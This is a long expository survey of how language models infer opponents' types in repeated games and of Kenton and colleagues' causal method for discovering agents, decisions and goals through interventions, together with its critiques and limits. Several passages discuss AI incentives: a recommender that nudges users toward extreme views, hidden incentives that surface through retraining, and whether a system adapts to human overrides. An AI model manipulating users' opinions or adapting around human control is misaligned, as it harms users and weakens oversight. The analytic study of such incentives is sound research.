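Language models have some knowledge of many kinds of opponent from their training, so they might be able to infer an opponent's type without learning each game from scratch. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends Kalai and Lehrer's argument to models that sample a hypothesis about the opponent and respond to it, much as in Thompson sampling. Kang proves that their play in a repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes Bayesian updating and a grain of truth, and excludes games such as rock–paper–scissors. Simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B in five games agreed with the theory, but the model followed the sampling procedure explicitly and played against copies of itself, which makes the grain-of-truth assumption easier to satisfy.

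Tests of how models update their beliefs are less encouraging. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) told three open-weight models that their opponent was one of two types. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the opponent's type from each model's internal activations. When the types differed only in how often they chose each action, the probes were right more than 75% of the time for the larger models, compared with 50% by chance. When each type also behaved differently in "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

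Sobotka and colleagues also measured how closely changes in these decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule. By round 10, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too weakly to new evidence. The models also did not fully use the information in their activations. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more by playing a best response to the decoded belief about the opponent's action frequencies.

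*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) distinguishes inferring an opponent's beliefs from using them. The game is repeated hide-and-seek, in which the seeker tries to match the opponent's action and the hider tries to avoid matching it. The opponents are programs that form explicit beliefs about what the language model will do next, so the researchers know those beliefs exactly. GPT-5.4 estimated these beliefs from recorded games with a mean squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 50%.

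In a separate test with 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time using its own estimates of the opponent's beliefs, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the true ones. Most of the difficulty was therefore in inferring the beliefs. The higher figure does not show sophisticated reasoning, because a simple rule could turn a correct belief into a good action in this game. A smaller model, which Xie and colleagues trained to forecast the opponent, showed a similar gap. Its error was 0.012 when it was given the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it had to infer them from the history.

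A model studying recorded games also cannot test the opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from early 2025 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma live. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents, without knowing their types, and saw only the last ten rounds at any time. They measured its beliefs by interrupting its written reasoning after each sentence and asking which type it was facing.

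Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model usually identified the type by rounds 11 to 20 and began to defect, which is the best response. Against an opponent that acted at random, it identified the type correctly only 26% of the time, but it still gave the best action, defecting, an average probability of 87%, because it tended to defect when uncertain.

Tit-for-tat was harder, and the model ended almost half of those rounds with the wrong belief. In 94.6% of these cases, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it, so part of the problem was poor inference. But Das and Dube point out that a low belief in the true type is not always a mistake, since several types can fit the same ten rounds. Once both players had been defecting for a while, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, because the two behave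 identically against a player who keeps defecting. With the payoffs used above, a player who cooperated once to tell them apart would lose one point.

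## Finding decisions, goals and agents by intervention

Kenton and colleagues' method takes a list of variables and the results of experiments on them, and works out which variables are decisions, which are goals and how many agents there are. It doesn't assume in advance that there are any agents, whereas a player who defects once to see whether its opponent retaliates already knows that it has an opponent.

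They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of agents as systems "moved by reasons".

Suppose the firm that sets its price to maximise profit has no costs and sells 100 − p units at a price of p. Its profit, p(100 − p), is highest at a price of 50. If customers become more sensitive to price and buy only 100 − 2p units, the best price falls to 25, and at the old price the firm would sell nothing. A firm that learns of the change and cuts its price to 25 fits the definition. A vending machine with a fixed price of 50 earns just as much before the change but, like the rock in the pipe, would not adapt to it.

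Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) for relying only on what a system actually does. Under that proposal, a system is an agent if mentioning an objective shortens the description of its behaviour, so the test would not distinguish the firm from the vending machine before the change. Kenton and colleagues add that the test is of little use when the behaviour is a single choice between two actions, because the description is already about as short as it can be.

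Under their own definition, whether a system is an agent depends on what is counted as part of it. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same applies to a neural network with fixed weights and the training that produced it.

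### Variables for how the world works

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has three variables in a chain. The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables and give each one a mechanism variable, which sets how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side. A graph with both kinds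 of variable is a mechanised causal graph.

If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it goes left, its chance is 30%, so a mouse that has learned this goes right.

An experimenter can intervene in two ways. An object-level intervention changes a single trial, for example by picking the mouse up after it has chosen and putting it down in the left square. This gives the mouse no reason to choose differently next time. A mechanism intervention changes the rule for every later trial, for example by putting the cheese on the left with 90% probability. The mouse can learn about this change. If it kept going right, it would find the cheese only 30% of the time, so it eventually switches to going left.

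To measure a mechanism in a repeated setting like this, the experimenter has to wait until the mouse has stopped learning and then watch many trials. An exact measurement would take infinitely many. Hammond and colleagues use the same construction for games, where mechanism interventions represent changes made before players choose their policies and object-level interventions represent later changes.

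People who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms do not affect each other. The law that relates air temperature to altitude, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. A policy is an exception, because the mouse's policy depends on the ice and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues search for agents by looking for dependencies of this kind.

### Drawing the arrows

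Algorithm 1 tests every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanisms. To find out whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter fixes all the others, varies the first and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it changes under any setting of the fixed variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second.

The table shows what happens to the mouse's policy under several settings of the ice and the cheese.

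| Chance of slipping | Cheese on the right | Finds cheese if it goes left | Finds cheese if it goes right | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Right |
| 40% | 90% | 42% | 58% | Right |
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Left |

Comparing the first and third rows gives an arrow from the slipping mechanism to the policy, and comparing the first and fourth gives one from the cheese mechanism to the policy. In the second row, making the ice somewhat more slippery leaves the best choice unchanged, so an experimenter who tried only that small change would miss the arrow from the slipping mechanism.

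A single difference is enough to draw an arrow, but ruling one out can require trying every setting of the other variables. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs to test and up to 262,144 settings of the remaining 18 variables for each pair. In a discussion of the online summary he wrote with colleagues, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which accounts for the pairs but not the settings. Faster methods exist, but they usually need stronger assumptions. Testing also takes longer because the system has to learn again after every change to a mechanism.

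The arrows so far do not show what the mouse wants. Its policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, although it cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it finds the cheese. Algorithm 1 therefore looks for terminal arrows, which connect a policy to something the agent values for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

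- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else.
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

The first test separates goals from means. To apply it to the ice, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese in half of all trials, regardless of where the mouse lands. The mouse's position then has no effect on whether it gets cheese, so the mouse has no reason to respond to a change in the ice. The arrow from the slipping mechanism is therefore not terminal. The arrow from the cheese mechanism passes the test automatically, because getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph.

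The second test checks whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice achieves. The experimenter makes the floor throw the mouse left or right at random, whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese should then not change the mouse's policy. If the policy still changed, something other than the consequences of the choice would have to explain it.

In both tests, the experimenter must cut the effects with a mechanism intervention that the mouse can learn about. If the floor became random in a single trial without warning, the mouse would keep using a policy suited to the old floor.

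### From arrows to agents

Algorithm 2 turns these results into a game graph, a type of diagram that Koller and Milch introduced to represent games with chance, decision and utility nodes. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities.

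The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, from the cheese mechanism to the policy. The choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and both belong to one agent. The position is a chance node. The algorithm has recovered the usual diagram of the mouse's problem without assuming that the mouse was making a decision.

If three variables form a causal chain and no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no decisions or utilities and returns an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

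Kenton and colleagues also consider an AI system whose decisions a human can override, a problem that Langlois and Everitt studied in 2021. The system's decision affects the world only through the action that remains after any override. The system would generally do worse if it ignored how the overrides work, so there is an arrow from the override mechanism to the system's policy. The arrow is not terminal, because overrides matter to the system only through their effects on its utility. The final game graph shows the override as a chance node and omits the arrow between mechanisms, so only the mechanised graph shows whether the system adapts to human control.

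### When the answer is guaranteed

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 together return the correct game graph under five assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, in which the decisions affect the utilities, and no two agents' groups are connected.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent chooses the policy that is best for it in every situation it could face, given what the others do.
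3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them in the same order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The proof constructs an experiment that would reveal any decision. In the mouse example, the fifth assumption lets the experimenter remove the ice and put the cheese permanently on the right. The mouse then goes right, by the second assumption. When the experimenter moves the cheese permanently to the left, the mouse goes left. This change in behaviour establishes the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy.

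The experimenter then makes the floor ignore the mouse's choice, so both directions are equally good. The third assumption ensures that the mouse does not happen to switch direction just as the cheese moves. If it did, the arrow would look non-terminal. When there are more variables between the decision and the utility, the experimenter makes each one copy the one before it, so the decision completely controls the utility. The first assumption guarantees a path along which to do this.

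The fourth assumption is partly a definition of a decision. Algorithm 2 labels any variable with an incoming terminal arrow a decision, so experiments cannot reveal a chance variable that violates the assumption. The theorem also applies only if the system is a game of the kind it describes and the experimenter knows every distribution exactly. It shows that the right experiments would identify the game, but not how many trials they would take.

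Algorithm 2 can find a decision under weaker conditions than it needs to get the whole graph right. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and this variable must matter enough to affect the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change which policy is best, in a way that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions, the algorithm will find the decision, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

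### Translating a game back into mechanisms

Algorithm 3 goes in the other direction, starting from a game graph and working out which mechanisms each policy should respond to, without any experiments. It relies on an idea from Koller and Milch, who call one decision strategically relevant to another if a player has to consider the policy at the first to choose the best policy at the second. They used strategic relevance to break large games into smaller ones that can be solved in sequence. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) extends the idea to chance and utility nodes, and Kenton and colleagues use this wider version.

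Koller and Milch also found a way to read relevance from the graph. To test whether a variable V is relevant to a decision D, they add an imaginary extra cause of V. V is relevant if, once we know D and everything the agent observed when choosing it, learning about the extra cause could still change our expectations about the agent's utilities that D affects.

A patch of oil on the floor might be an extra cause of the mouse's position. Even if we know which way the mouse chose to go, learning about the oil changes our estimate of the mouse's chance of finding the cheese. The position is therefore relevant to the choice, and Algorithm 3 draws an arrow from the slipping mechanism to the policy. If a light came on whenever the mouse got the cheese, a loose wire could affect the light. Learning about the wire would not change our estimate of the mouse's chance of finding the cheese, so the algorithm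 draws no arrow from the light's mechanism to the policy.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains that a variable that passes the test affects the best choice under some probabilities and policies. It may not affect the best choice at the actual values, as when the chance of slipping changes from 25% to 40%.

To complete the translation, Algorithm 3 marks an arrow as terminal if it comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's utilities and the decision can affect that utility along a path that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under the same five assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 to a game graph and then Algorithm 2 to the result recovers the original graph.

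Translating a mechanised graph to a game graph and back does not always recover the original, because the game graph can lose information. The second translation theorem therefore requires every mechanism with an incoming arrow to also have an incoming terminal arrow. This rules out mechanisms that respond to something but are not policies.

A content-recommendation system shows why the lost information can matter. It might nudge users towards extreme views because people with such views click more predictably. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. In the game graph, changing the user's opinions has no effect on the predicted clicks, so the system appears to have no incentive to change them.

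Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the designers obtain the predictions. If they train the model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the data, which changes the predictions and then the system's policy. The mechanised graph includes this path from the way opinions change, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the policy, but the game graph cannot represent it. If the designers instead obtain the predictions in a way that does not depend on how recommendations change people, the path disappears and the original conclusion may hold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an analysis of incentives based on a game graph only if no mechanism other than a policy has incoming arrows.

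### The actor and the critic

Their example with more than one agent is an actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses these estimates to choose an action. The action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward.

In the model, the actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate of the reward for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its estimate is accurate. Neither utility is the reward itself.

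*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) works through a version with two actions and two states. Suppose one action, "wait", leads to the high state 20% of the time, and the other, "push", 80% of the time. The chance of a reward of 1 is 90% in the high state and 10% in the low state. The expected reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for waiting and 0.74 for pushing. The table shows what happens if an experimenter reverses the rewards, so that the low state becomes the better one.

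| Situation | Critic's estimate for waiting | Critic's estimate for pushing | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.26 | 0.74 | Push |
| Reversed rewards, critic held fixed | 0.26 | 0.74 | Push |
| Reversed rewards, critic adapts | 0.74 | 0.26 | Wait |

The actor responds to the critic's policy but not directly to the reward mechanism or the mechanism that sets how actions affect the state. Algorithm 1 therefore draws arrows from both mechanisms to the critic's policy, and from the critic's policy to the actor's, but none directly from either mechanism to the actor's policy.

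The critic would stop responding to the state and reward mechanisms if they no longer affected the accuracy of its estimates, so the arrows from those mechanisms are not terminal. The terminal arrows run from the accuracy mechanism to the critic's policy and from the mechanism for Y to the actor's policy. No terminal arrow connects these two pairs, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one.

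A modeller could easily draw a different diagram, with the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a chance node. By a standard rule, a single agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. Here, the path runs from the critic's estimates to Y and then to accuracy. The state and the reward are not on it, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence either.

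That conclusion is wrong in practice, because the system as a whole learns to choose actions that bring reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt such analyses. Kenton and colleagues attribute the mistake to leaving the actor out of the diagram. A correct experiment would show the actor's policy responding to changes in the critic's estimates and in how those estimates affect Y, so the diagram would include the actor.

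However, adding the actor does not by itself reveal the incentive to influence the reward. The single-agent rule does not apply when there are two agents, and Kenton and colleagues leave finding a rule for several agents to future work. They suggest that a coarser diagram, which omits the critic and shows a single agent choosing actions to obtain reward, is also accurate.

Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the coarser diagram, and they supply one. The critic's estimate for each action is that action's expected reward, so the actor's rule of choosing the action with the higher estimate becomes a rule of choosing the action with the higher expected reward. The coarse and detailed models then give the same action after any change to the state or reward mechanisms, so the coarse model correctly predicts the results of these experiments. The proof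 assumes that the critic's estimates are right for both actions, although the critic's utility depends only on its estimate for the action the actor takes. To get both estimates right, a real critic would need the actor to try both actions.

Experiments can therefore support two different counts of the agents in one system, depending on which variables the modeller includes. The two counts can be compatible, just as a company can be described both as one firm and as many employees. But several agents working together do not always form a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents share a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone, but a single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for each.

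They also tested the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with its own utility. When the median vote decided the outcome, the total error across the countries was 0.142, compared with 1.248 when they assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating countries as agents was worse than assuming no change, with errors of 5.077 and 4.645 respectively. The simulation suggests that whether a group behaves like one agent can depend on how it makes decisions, although any model that makes a fixed prediction would have difficulty with a randomly chosen decision-maker.

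All-zero payoffs fit any play in a game, and a constant utility likewise makes all of a variable's behaviour equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues note that every variable therefore counts as an agent if we allow constant utilities. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour responds to some change in the other mechanisms, so the rock in the pipe is at most a trivial agent.

### Deciding what counts as a mechanism

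The algorithms need to know in advance which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the definition does not settle this. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it. The algorithms find no agent if the cheese's location, the mouse's movement and whether it gets the cheese are drawn as three ordinary variables, but they find one if the same causal structure is represented with mechanism variables. MacDermott knew the method well, having co-written *Discovering Agents*.

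Ryan Carey made a similar point in response to the online summary by Kenton and colleagues. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects the decisions of its designers.

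Everitt also pointed to a way to derive mechanisms from a repeated game. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines and receives a reward each time. Its policy in the second round depends on its first choice and reward, and that reward depends on how the machines pay out. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, an arrow remains from the payout mechanism to the second-round policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds gives a mechanised graph with a terminal arrow from payouts to policy, and Algorithm 2 then finds a decision and a utility.

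This gives the distinction a concrete meaning when a system faces the same situation many times and changes its policy only between rounds. The distinction is less clear when a system can change its policy during a round. A critical response to the post by Kenton and colleagues raises this objection for people and other agents who plan explicitly, since they may revise a policy after a single event, and others may anticipate the revision.

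The choice of object-level variables affects the labels too. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. If the model contains the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the model contains only the blueprint and the thermometer, producing the right kind of thermometer becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, but two researchers could do faultless experiments and still disagree about what the designer wanted because they measured different variables.

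The examples in *Discovering Agents* are all analytic. Kenton and colleagues reason about how an ideal mouse, actor or critic would respond to each intervention and apply the algorithms to those responses, without running experiments on trained systems. The examples show that the algorithms produce sensible diagrams when the responses are known, but not that anyone can measure a real system's responses well enough. MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as theoretical rather than practical. Everitt considers its main value conceptual and has written that it is almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms exist. Kenton and colleagues are more hopeful about software simulations, where experiments are easy to run and a researcher can change the rules and let the system learn again.

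## When agent discovery fails, and what observation alone can show

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the ice and cheese in a mouse's environment, then waiting for it to learn, to find out whether it makes decisions. Nobody can run this kind of experiment on a national economy, and an analyst often has only a record of what a system did. Such a record can show a lot about how variables affect each other, but it usually can't show which of them are decisions.

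### Why a decision looks like a chance variable

Once every player has settled on a policy, a multi-agent influence diagram works like an ordinary causal model. Each decision then has fixed probabilities given what the player observes, like a chance node. As Vonk and colleagues point out, an ordinary causal graph does not distinguish between chance, decision and utility nodes, so observers cannot use the data it generates to tell these types apart.

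Suppose we replace the mouse with a device that always sets off to the right. As before, the ice sends it the opposite way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Both the mouse and the device find the cheese in 70% of trials. Each combination of choice, position and cheese location is as common in one record as in the other, however long the records are. The mouse and the device behave differently only after the cheese starts appearing mostly on the left.

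| | Cheese on the right 90% of the time | Cheese on the left 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, once it has learned | Goes right, finds cheese 70% of the time | Goes left, finds cheese 70% of the time |
| Device | Goes right, finds cheese 70% of the time | Goes right, finds cheese 30% of the time |

Experiments on single trials can't tell the two apart. If a researcher moves either of them to the left square after it has set off, it finds cheese there 10% of the time under the original rules, and it sets off to the right again in the next trial. Only a lasting change that the mouse has time to learn about can distinguish them. Similarly, a neural network with frozen weights can behave exactly like one that is still learning as long as its environment stays the same.

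*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. It constructs pairs of models that have the same causal graph, the same optimal policy or the same passive data, but in which a question about a mechanism has different answers. In the worst case, someone who knows only what the two models share can do no better than toss a coin. Graphs and passive data may still be informative, but they can leave such questions open.

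Watching a system in many situations does not remove the ambiguity either. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat a system as a policy, a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and pair it with an environment in which some event counts as success. They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some environment and goal. So the device that always goes right is a perfect agent for some goal, such as going right. McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle.

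Policies that involve chance are never uniquely optimal unless the system has some limitation. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. A driver who always exits takes the wrong one, and a driver who never exits misses both. Exiting with probability one half succeeds 25% of the time, which is the best a driver with no memory can do.

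The goals in this theorem can be very artificial. A goal of going right concerns only the device's own movement, so no change to the ice or the cheese could be evidence against it. A goal of reaching the right square is easier to test. If the floor starts sending the device the opposite way 75% of the time, a system with that goal should set off to the left, but the device will not. Behaviour under changed conditions can therefore rule out many goals about consequences, though some goal will always fit.

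A record is also more informative if it includes the time when the mouse was still learning. Suppose the mouse repeats its last choice after finding cheese and switches after missing it. Whether it finds cheese depends partly on whether it slips. If the slips are random, they act as natural experiments, and an observer who sees the mouse repeating and switching in this way could conclude that it responds to results. A device that always goes right, or one that chooses at random, would not show this pattern. Once the mouse has stopped learning, new trials add no evidence of this kind.

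### Using changes that nobody arranged

Sometimes conditions change without an experimenter. Suppose an observer watches for four seasons while the ice and the cheese vary. The table compares the mouse with two devices, one that always goes right and one that a keeper points at the side with more cheese.

| Season | Chance of slipping | Cheese on the right | Mouse | Fixed device | Device pointed by the keeper |
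|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90% | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | Left | Right | Left |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | Left | Right | Right |
| 4 | 75% | 10% | Right | Right | Left |

Seasons 1 and 2 are enough to distinguish the mouse from the fixed device, but not from the pointed device, because the keeper is a hidden cause that makes the direction change whenever the cheese does. The mouse and the pointed device differ in the seasons with more ice, since the mouse allows for slipping and the keeper does not. A keeper who also allowed for slipping would produce the same record as the mouse in all four seasons. The keeper and the device together would then adapt, like a thermostat and its designers, but the record would not show which part adapted.

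An observer who treats the seasons as substitutes for mechanism interventions has to assume that nothing else affecting the mouse's choice changed at the same time. This assumption resembles the exclusion restrictions that economists use when one airline's costs change. The mouse's behaviour could also influence how the cheese is distributed, if someone put more cheese wherever the mouse tended to go. Knowing whether the mouse's behaviour or the cheese distribution changed first would help rule this out.

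Another assumption is that the mouse noticed the change and had time to learn. If it did not respond, it may have been unaware of the change, or the change may have been too small to alter its best choice. For example, when the share of cheese on the right falls from 90% to 60%, going right still finds it 55% of the time, compared with 45% for going left. Natural changes are therefore more useful for detecting adaptation than for ruling it out.

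Even a clear response doesn't show what the mouse wants. The two tests for terminal arrows need unusual conditions, such as seasons in which the mouse gets cheese wherever it lands. An experimenter can create these conditions, but they may never occur naturally.

Kenton and colleagues assumed access to experimental data and left open when observational data would be enough. Several methods learn causal structure from changing environments, but finding decisions is a different task. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes one of these methods, invariant causal prediction, which looks for a variable's causes by finding other variables that predict it in the same way in every environment. This would work for the mouse's position if only the cheese moved, because the effect of the choice on the position would stay the same. It would fail for the choice itself, because the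 policy changes and nothing else in the trial predicts the choice in the same way across seasons. That failure hints at adaptation, but a mechanism that changed for an unrelated reason would cause it too.

The observer may not even know when the seasons changed. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) studies how to detect changes in a causal graph when nobody has recorded the conditions behind each observation. This could help find the seasons, but it would still not label the decisions.

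Other methods assume that the decisions or agents are already known. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) explains how to learn an influence diagram from data when the decision-maker has specified the utilities and the analyst knows which variables are decisions. The analyst then only has to learn the causal structure of the chance variables. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) separates the fixed rules of an environment from the changing strategies of its players, but it takes the list of players as given.

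*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that an analyst who has the labels, and so knows the decision and the utility, can work out the environment's causal structure just from how the decision responds to interventions on the environment. For example, if a mouse is known to want cheese and switches direction when someone changes the floor, the analyst can infer that the floor affects where the mouse ends up. The responses don't have to be perfect. In simulations that allowed losses of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between two decisions, the method found the correct structure about 90% of the time.

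### When mechanisms respond to one another

Many methods for environments that change rely on the usual assumption that mechanisms do not affect each other. Under the full principle of independent causal mechanisms, knowing one mechanism also gives no information about the others.

Suppose half of the weather stations in one country are on mountains, compared with a tenth in another. In both countries, 80% of mountain stations and 20% of lowland stations report frost. If altitude causes frost, the countries differ only in the share of stations on mountains. If we instead treat frost as the cause of altitude, they differ in both the share of stations reporting frost (50% versus 26%) and the share of frosty stations that are on mountains (80% versus 31%). Under the principle, it would be a coincidence for both to change together, so the data favour altitude as the cause.

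In *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use this idea to find the direction of causation even between two variables. Their method, CD-NOD, adds a variable that records the environment or the time. If an original variable is still statistically linked to the added one after accounting for the rest, they infer that the original variable's mechanism has changed.

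CD-NOD can miss a change in the rule for getting cheese when the mouse adapts to it. The cheese moves from one side to the other between seasons 1 and 2, but the mouse finds it 70% of the time in both, so finding cheese is independent of the season. CD-NOD assumes that independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than a numerical coincidence, so it would report that the rule had stayed the same. With the fixed device, the success rate falls to 30%, and the method could detect the change. The mouse's success rates match exactly only because the two seasons are mirror images. If the cheese were on the left 80% of the time instead of 90%, the mouse's success rate would fall to 65%, and enough data would reveal the change.

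The method would then have to handle two mechanisms that change together, the policy and the rule for getting cheese. Huang and colleagues treat related changes as if an unobserved quantity influenced both mechanisms. This fits the keeper who moves the cheese and points the device, but the method would give the same explanation when the mouse learns. They tested the method on brain scans and on prices from the Hong Kong and US stock markets. The independence assumption needs particular care for stocks, because traders respond to changes in how prices behave.

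The same problem can arise in medicine. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a test for hidden causes that affect both treatment and recovery. The test assumes that how doctors assign treatments and how patients respond vary independently between environments, such as hospitals. But doctors at hospitals where a drug works well may prescribe it more often because they have seen the results. The two would then be related, and the test could indicate a hidden cause even if the analyst had measured everything that affects both treatment and recovery within each hospital.

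*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which includes applications to social surveys, also assumes that mechanisms change independently. Kenton and colleagues argue that this principle fails for any policy and for any mechanism that matters to a policy. They give sociological data and data from reinforcement learning during training as likely examples. They hope their first algorithm could find the dependent mechanisms, so that analysts could apply the principle only where it holds. But the algorithm needs experiments on those mechanisms, and analysts often use the principle because they can't run them.

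Dependence between mechanisms isn't enough to show that a system is an agent. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of an immune system that changes its response to a virus after past exposures. To decide whether the response is a decision in Kenton and colleagues' sense, a researcher would also have to check whether the immune system stopped adapting its response when that response no longer affected the virus.

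In the content-recommendation example, the designers train the click predictions on past clicks, and the problematic mechanism is the system's utility mechanism, not a policy's. If a researcher watched the system only while the prediction model stayed fixed, the observations would support the reassuring game graph. To see the hidden dependence, the researcher would have to follow the system through retraining after users began to react differently.

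An online critic of *Discovering Agents* argued that the example mixes two levels, because the graph shows the system's model of the user, which is a learned mechanism, as an ordinary variable. This objection to the graph is reasonable, but it reinforces the warning about game graphs, since the graph doesn't show how the model was learned.

### Wrong labels from perfect experiments

Agent discovery can fail even when the researcher can run every experiment, for example when agents share a utility. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and a robot has to infer which from the person's actions. Each makes two decisions, and both have the same utility, which is high if the person gets the right drink. All four policies respond to changes in what makes the utility high, so terminal arrows connect them to the same utility. The second algorithm therefore assigns all four decisions to a single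 agent.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that memory could help to distinguish one agent from several. The best way for the person to signal a preference depends on how the robot interprets signals, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the person signals. This mutual dependence doesn't arise within a single agent that remembers enough of what it knew and did earlier. Using the proposal could still lead us to mistake one forgetful agent, like the driver looking for the second exit, for several agents with good memories.

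Another option, used by Jørgensen and colleagues, is to attach a utility function to each agent instead of drawing utilities as nodes in the graph. Two agents can then care about the same variable in opposite ways, as when one wants more bicycles and the other wants fewer. This makes it easier to describe agents with related goals, but it doesn't by itself determine how many agents share one goal.

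Discovery can also miss an agent whose decision affects its utility only through another agent's policy. Suppose a council decides each morning whether to grit an icy path, and a cyclist decides whether to ride without knowing if it has been gritted. The cyclist cares about safety, which gritting improves, and the council wants as many people as possible to ride. On any given morning, gritting has no effect on whether the cyclist rides, so there is no causal path from the council's decision to its utility. But a cyclist who learns that the council usually grits will ride more often, so a far-sighted council has a reason to grit.

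The first algorithm misses this reason because it holds the cyclist's policy fixed while testing the council's. Gritting then makes no difference to the council, so the algorithm finds no response to the council's goal. It identifies the cyclist as an agent but labels the council's decision and utility as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem and leave open which real agents learn to influence others through their policies.

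Omitting a variable causes a different kind of error. If the researcher leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the position becomes the last variable in the chain. The mouse changes direction when the floor becomes slippery enough, so the algorithms infer that its goal is to reach the right square. This fits every experiment that varies the ice, as long as the cheese stays mostly on the right. If the cheese moves to the left, the mouse will aim for the left square, and the inferred goal will give the wrong prediction.

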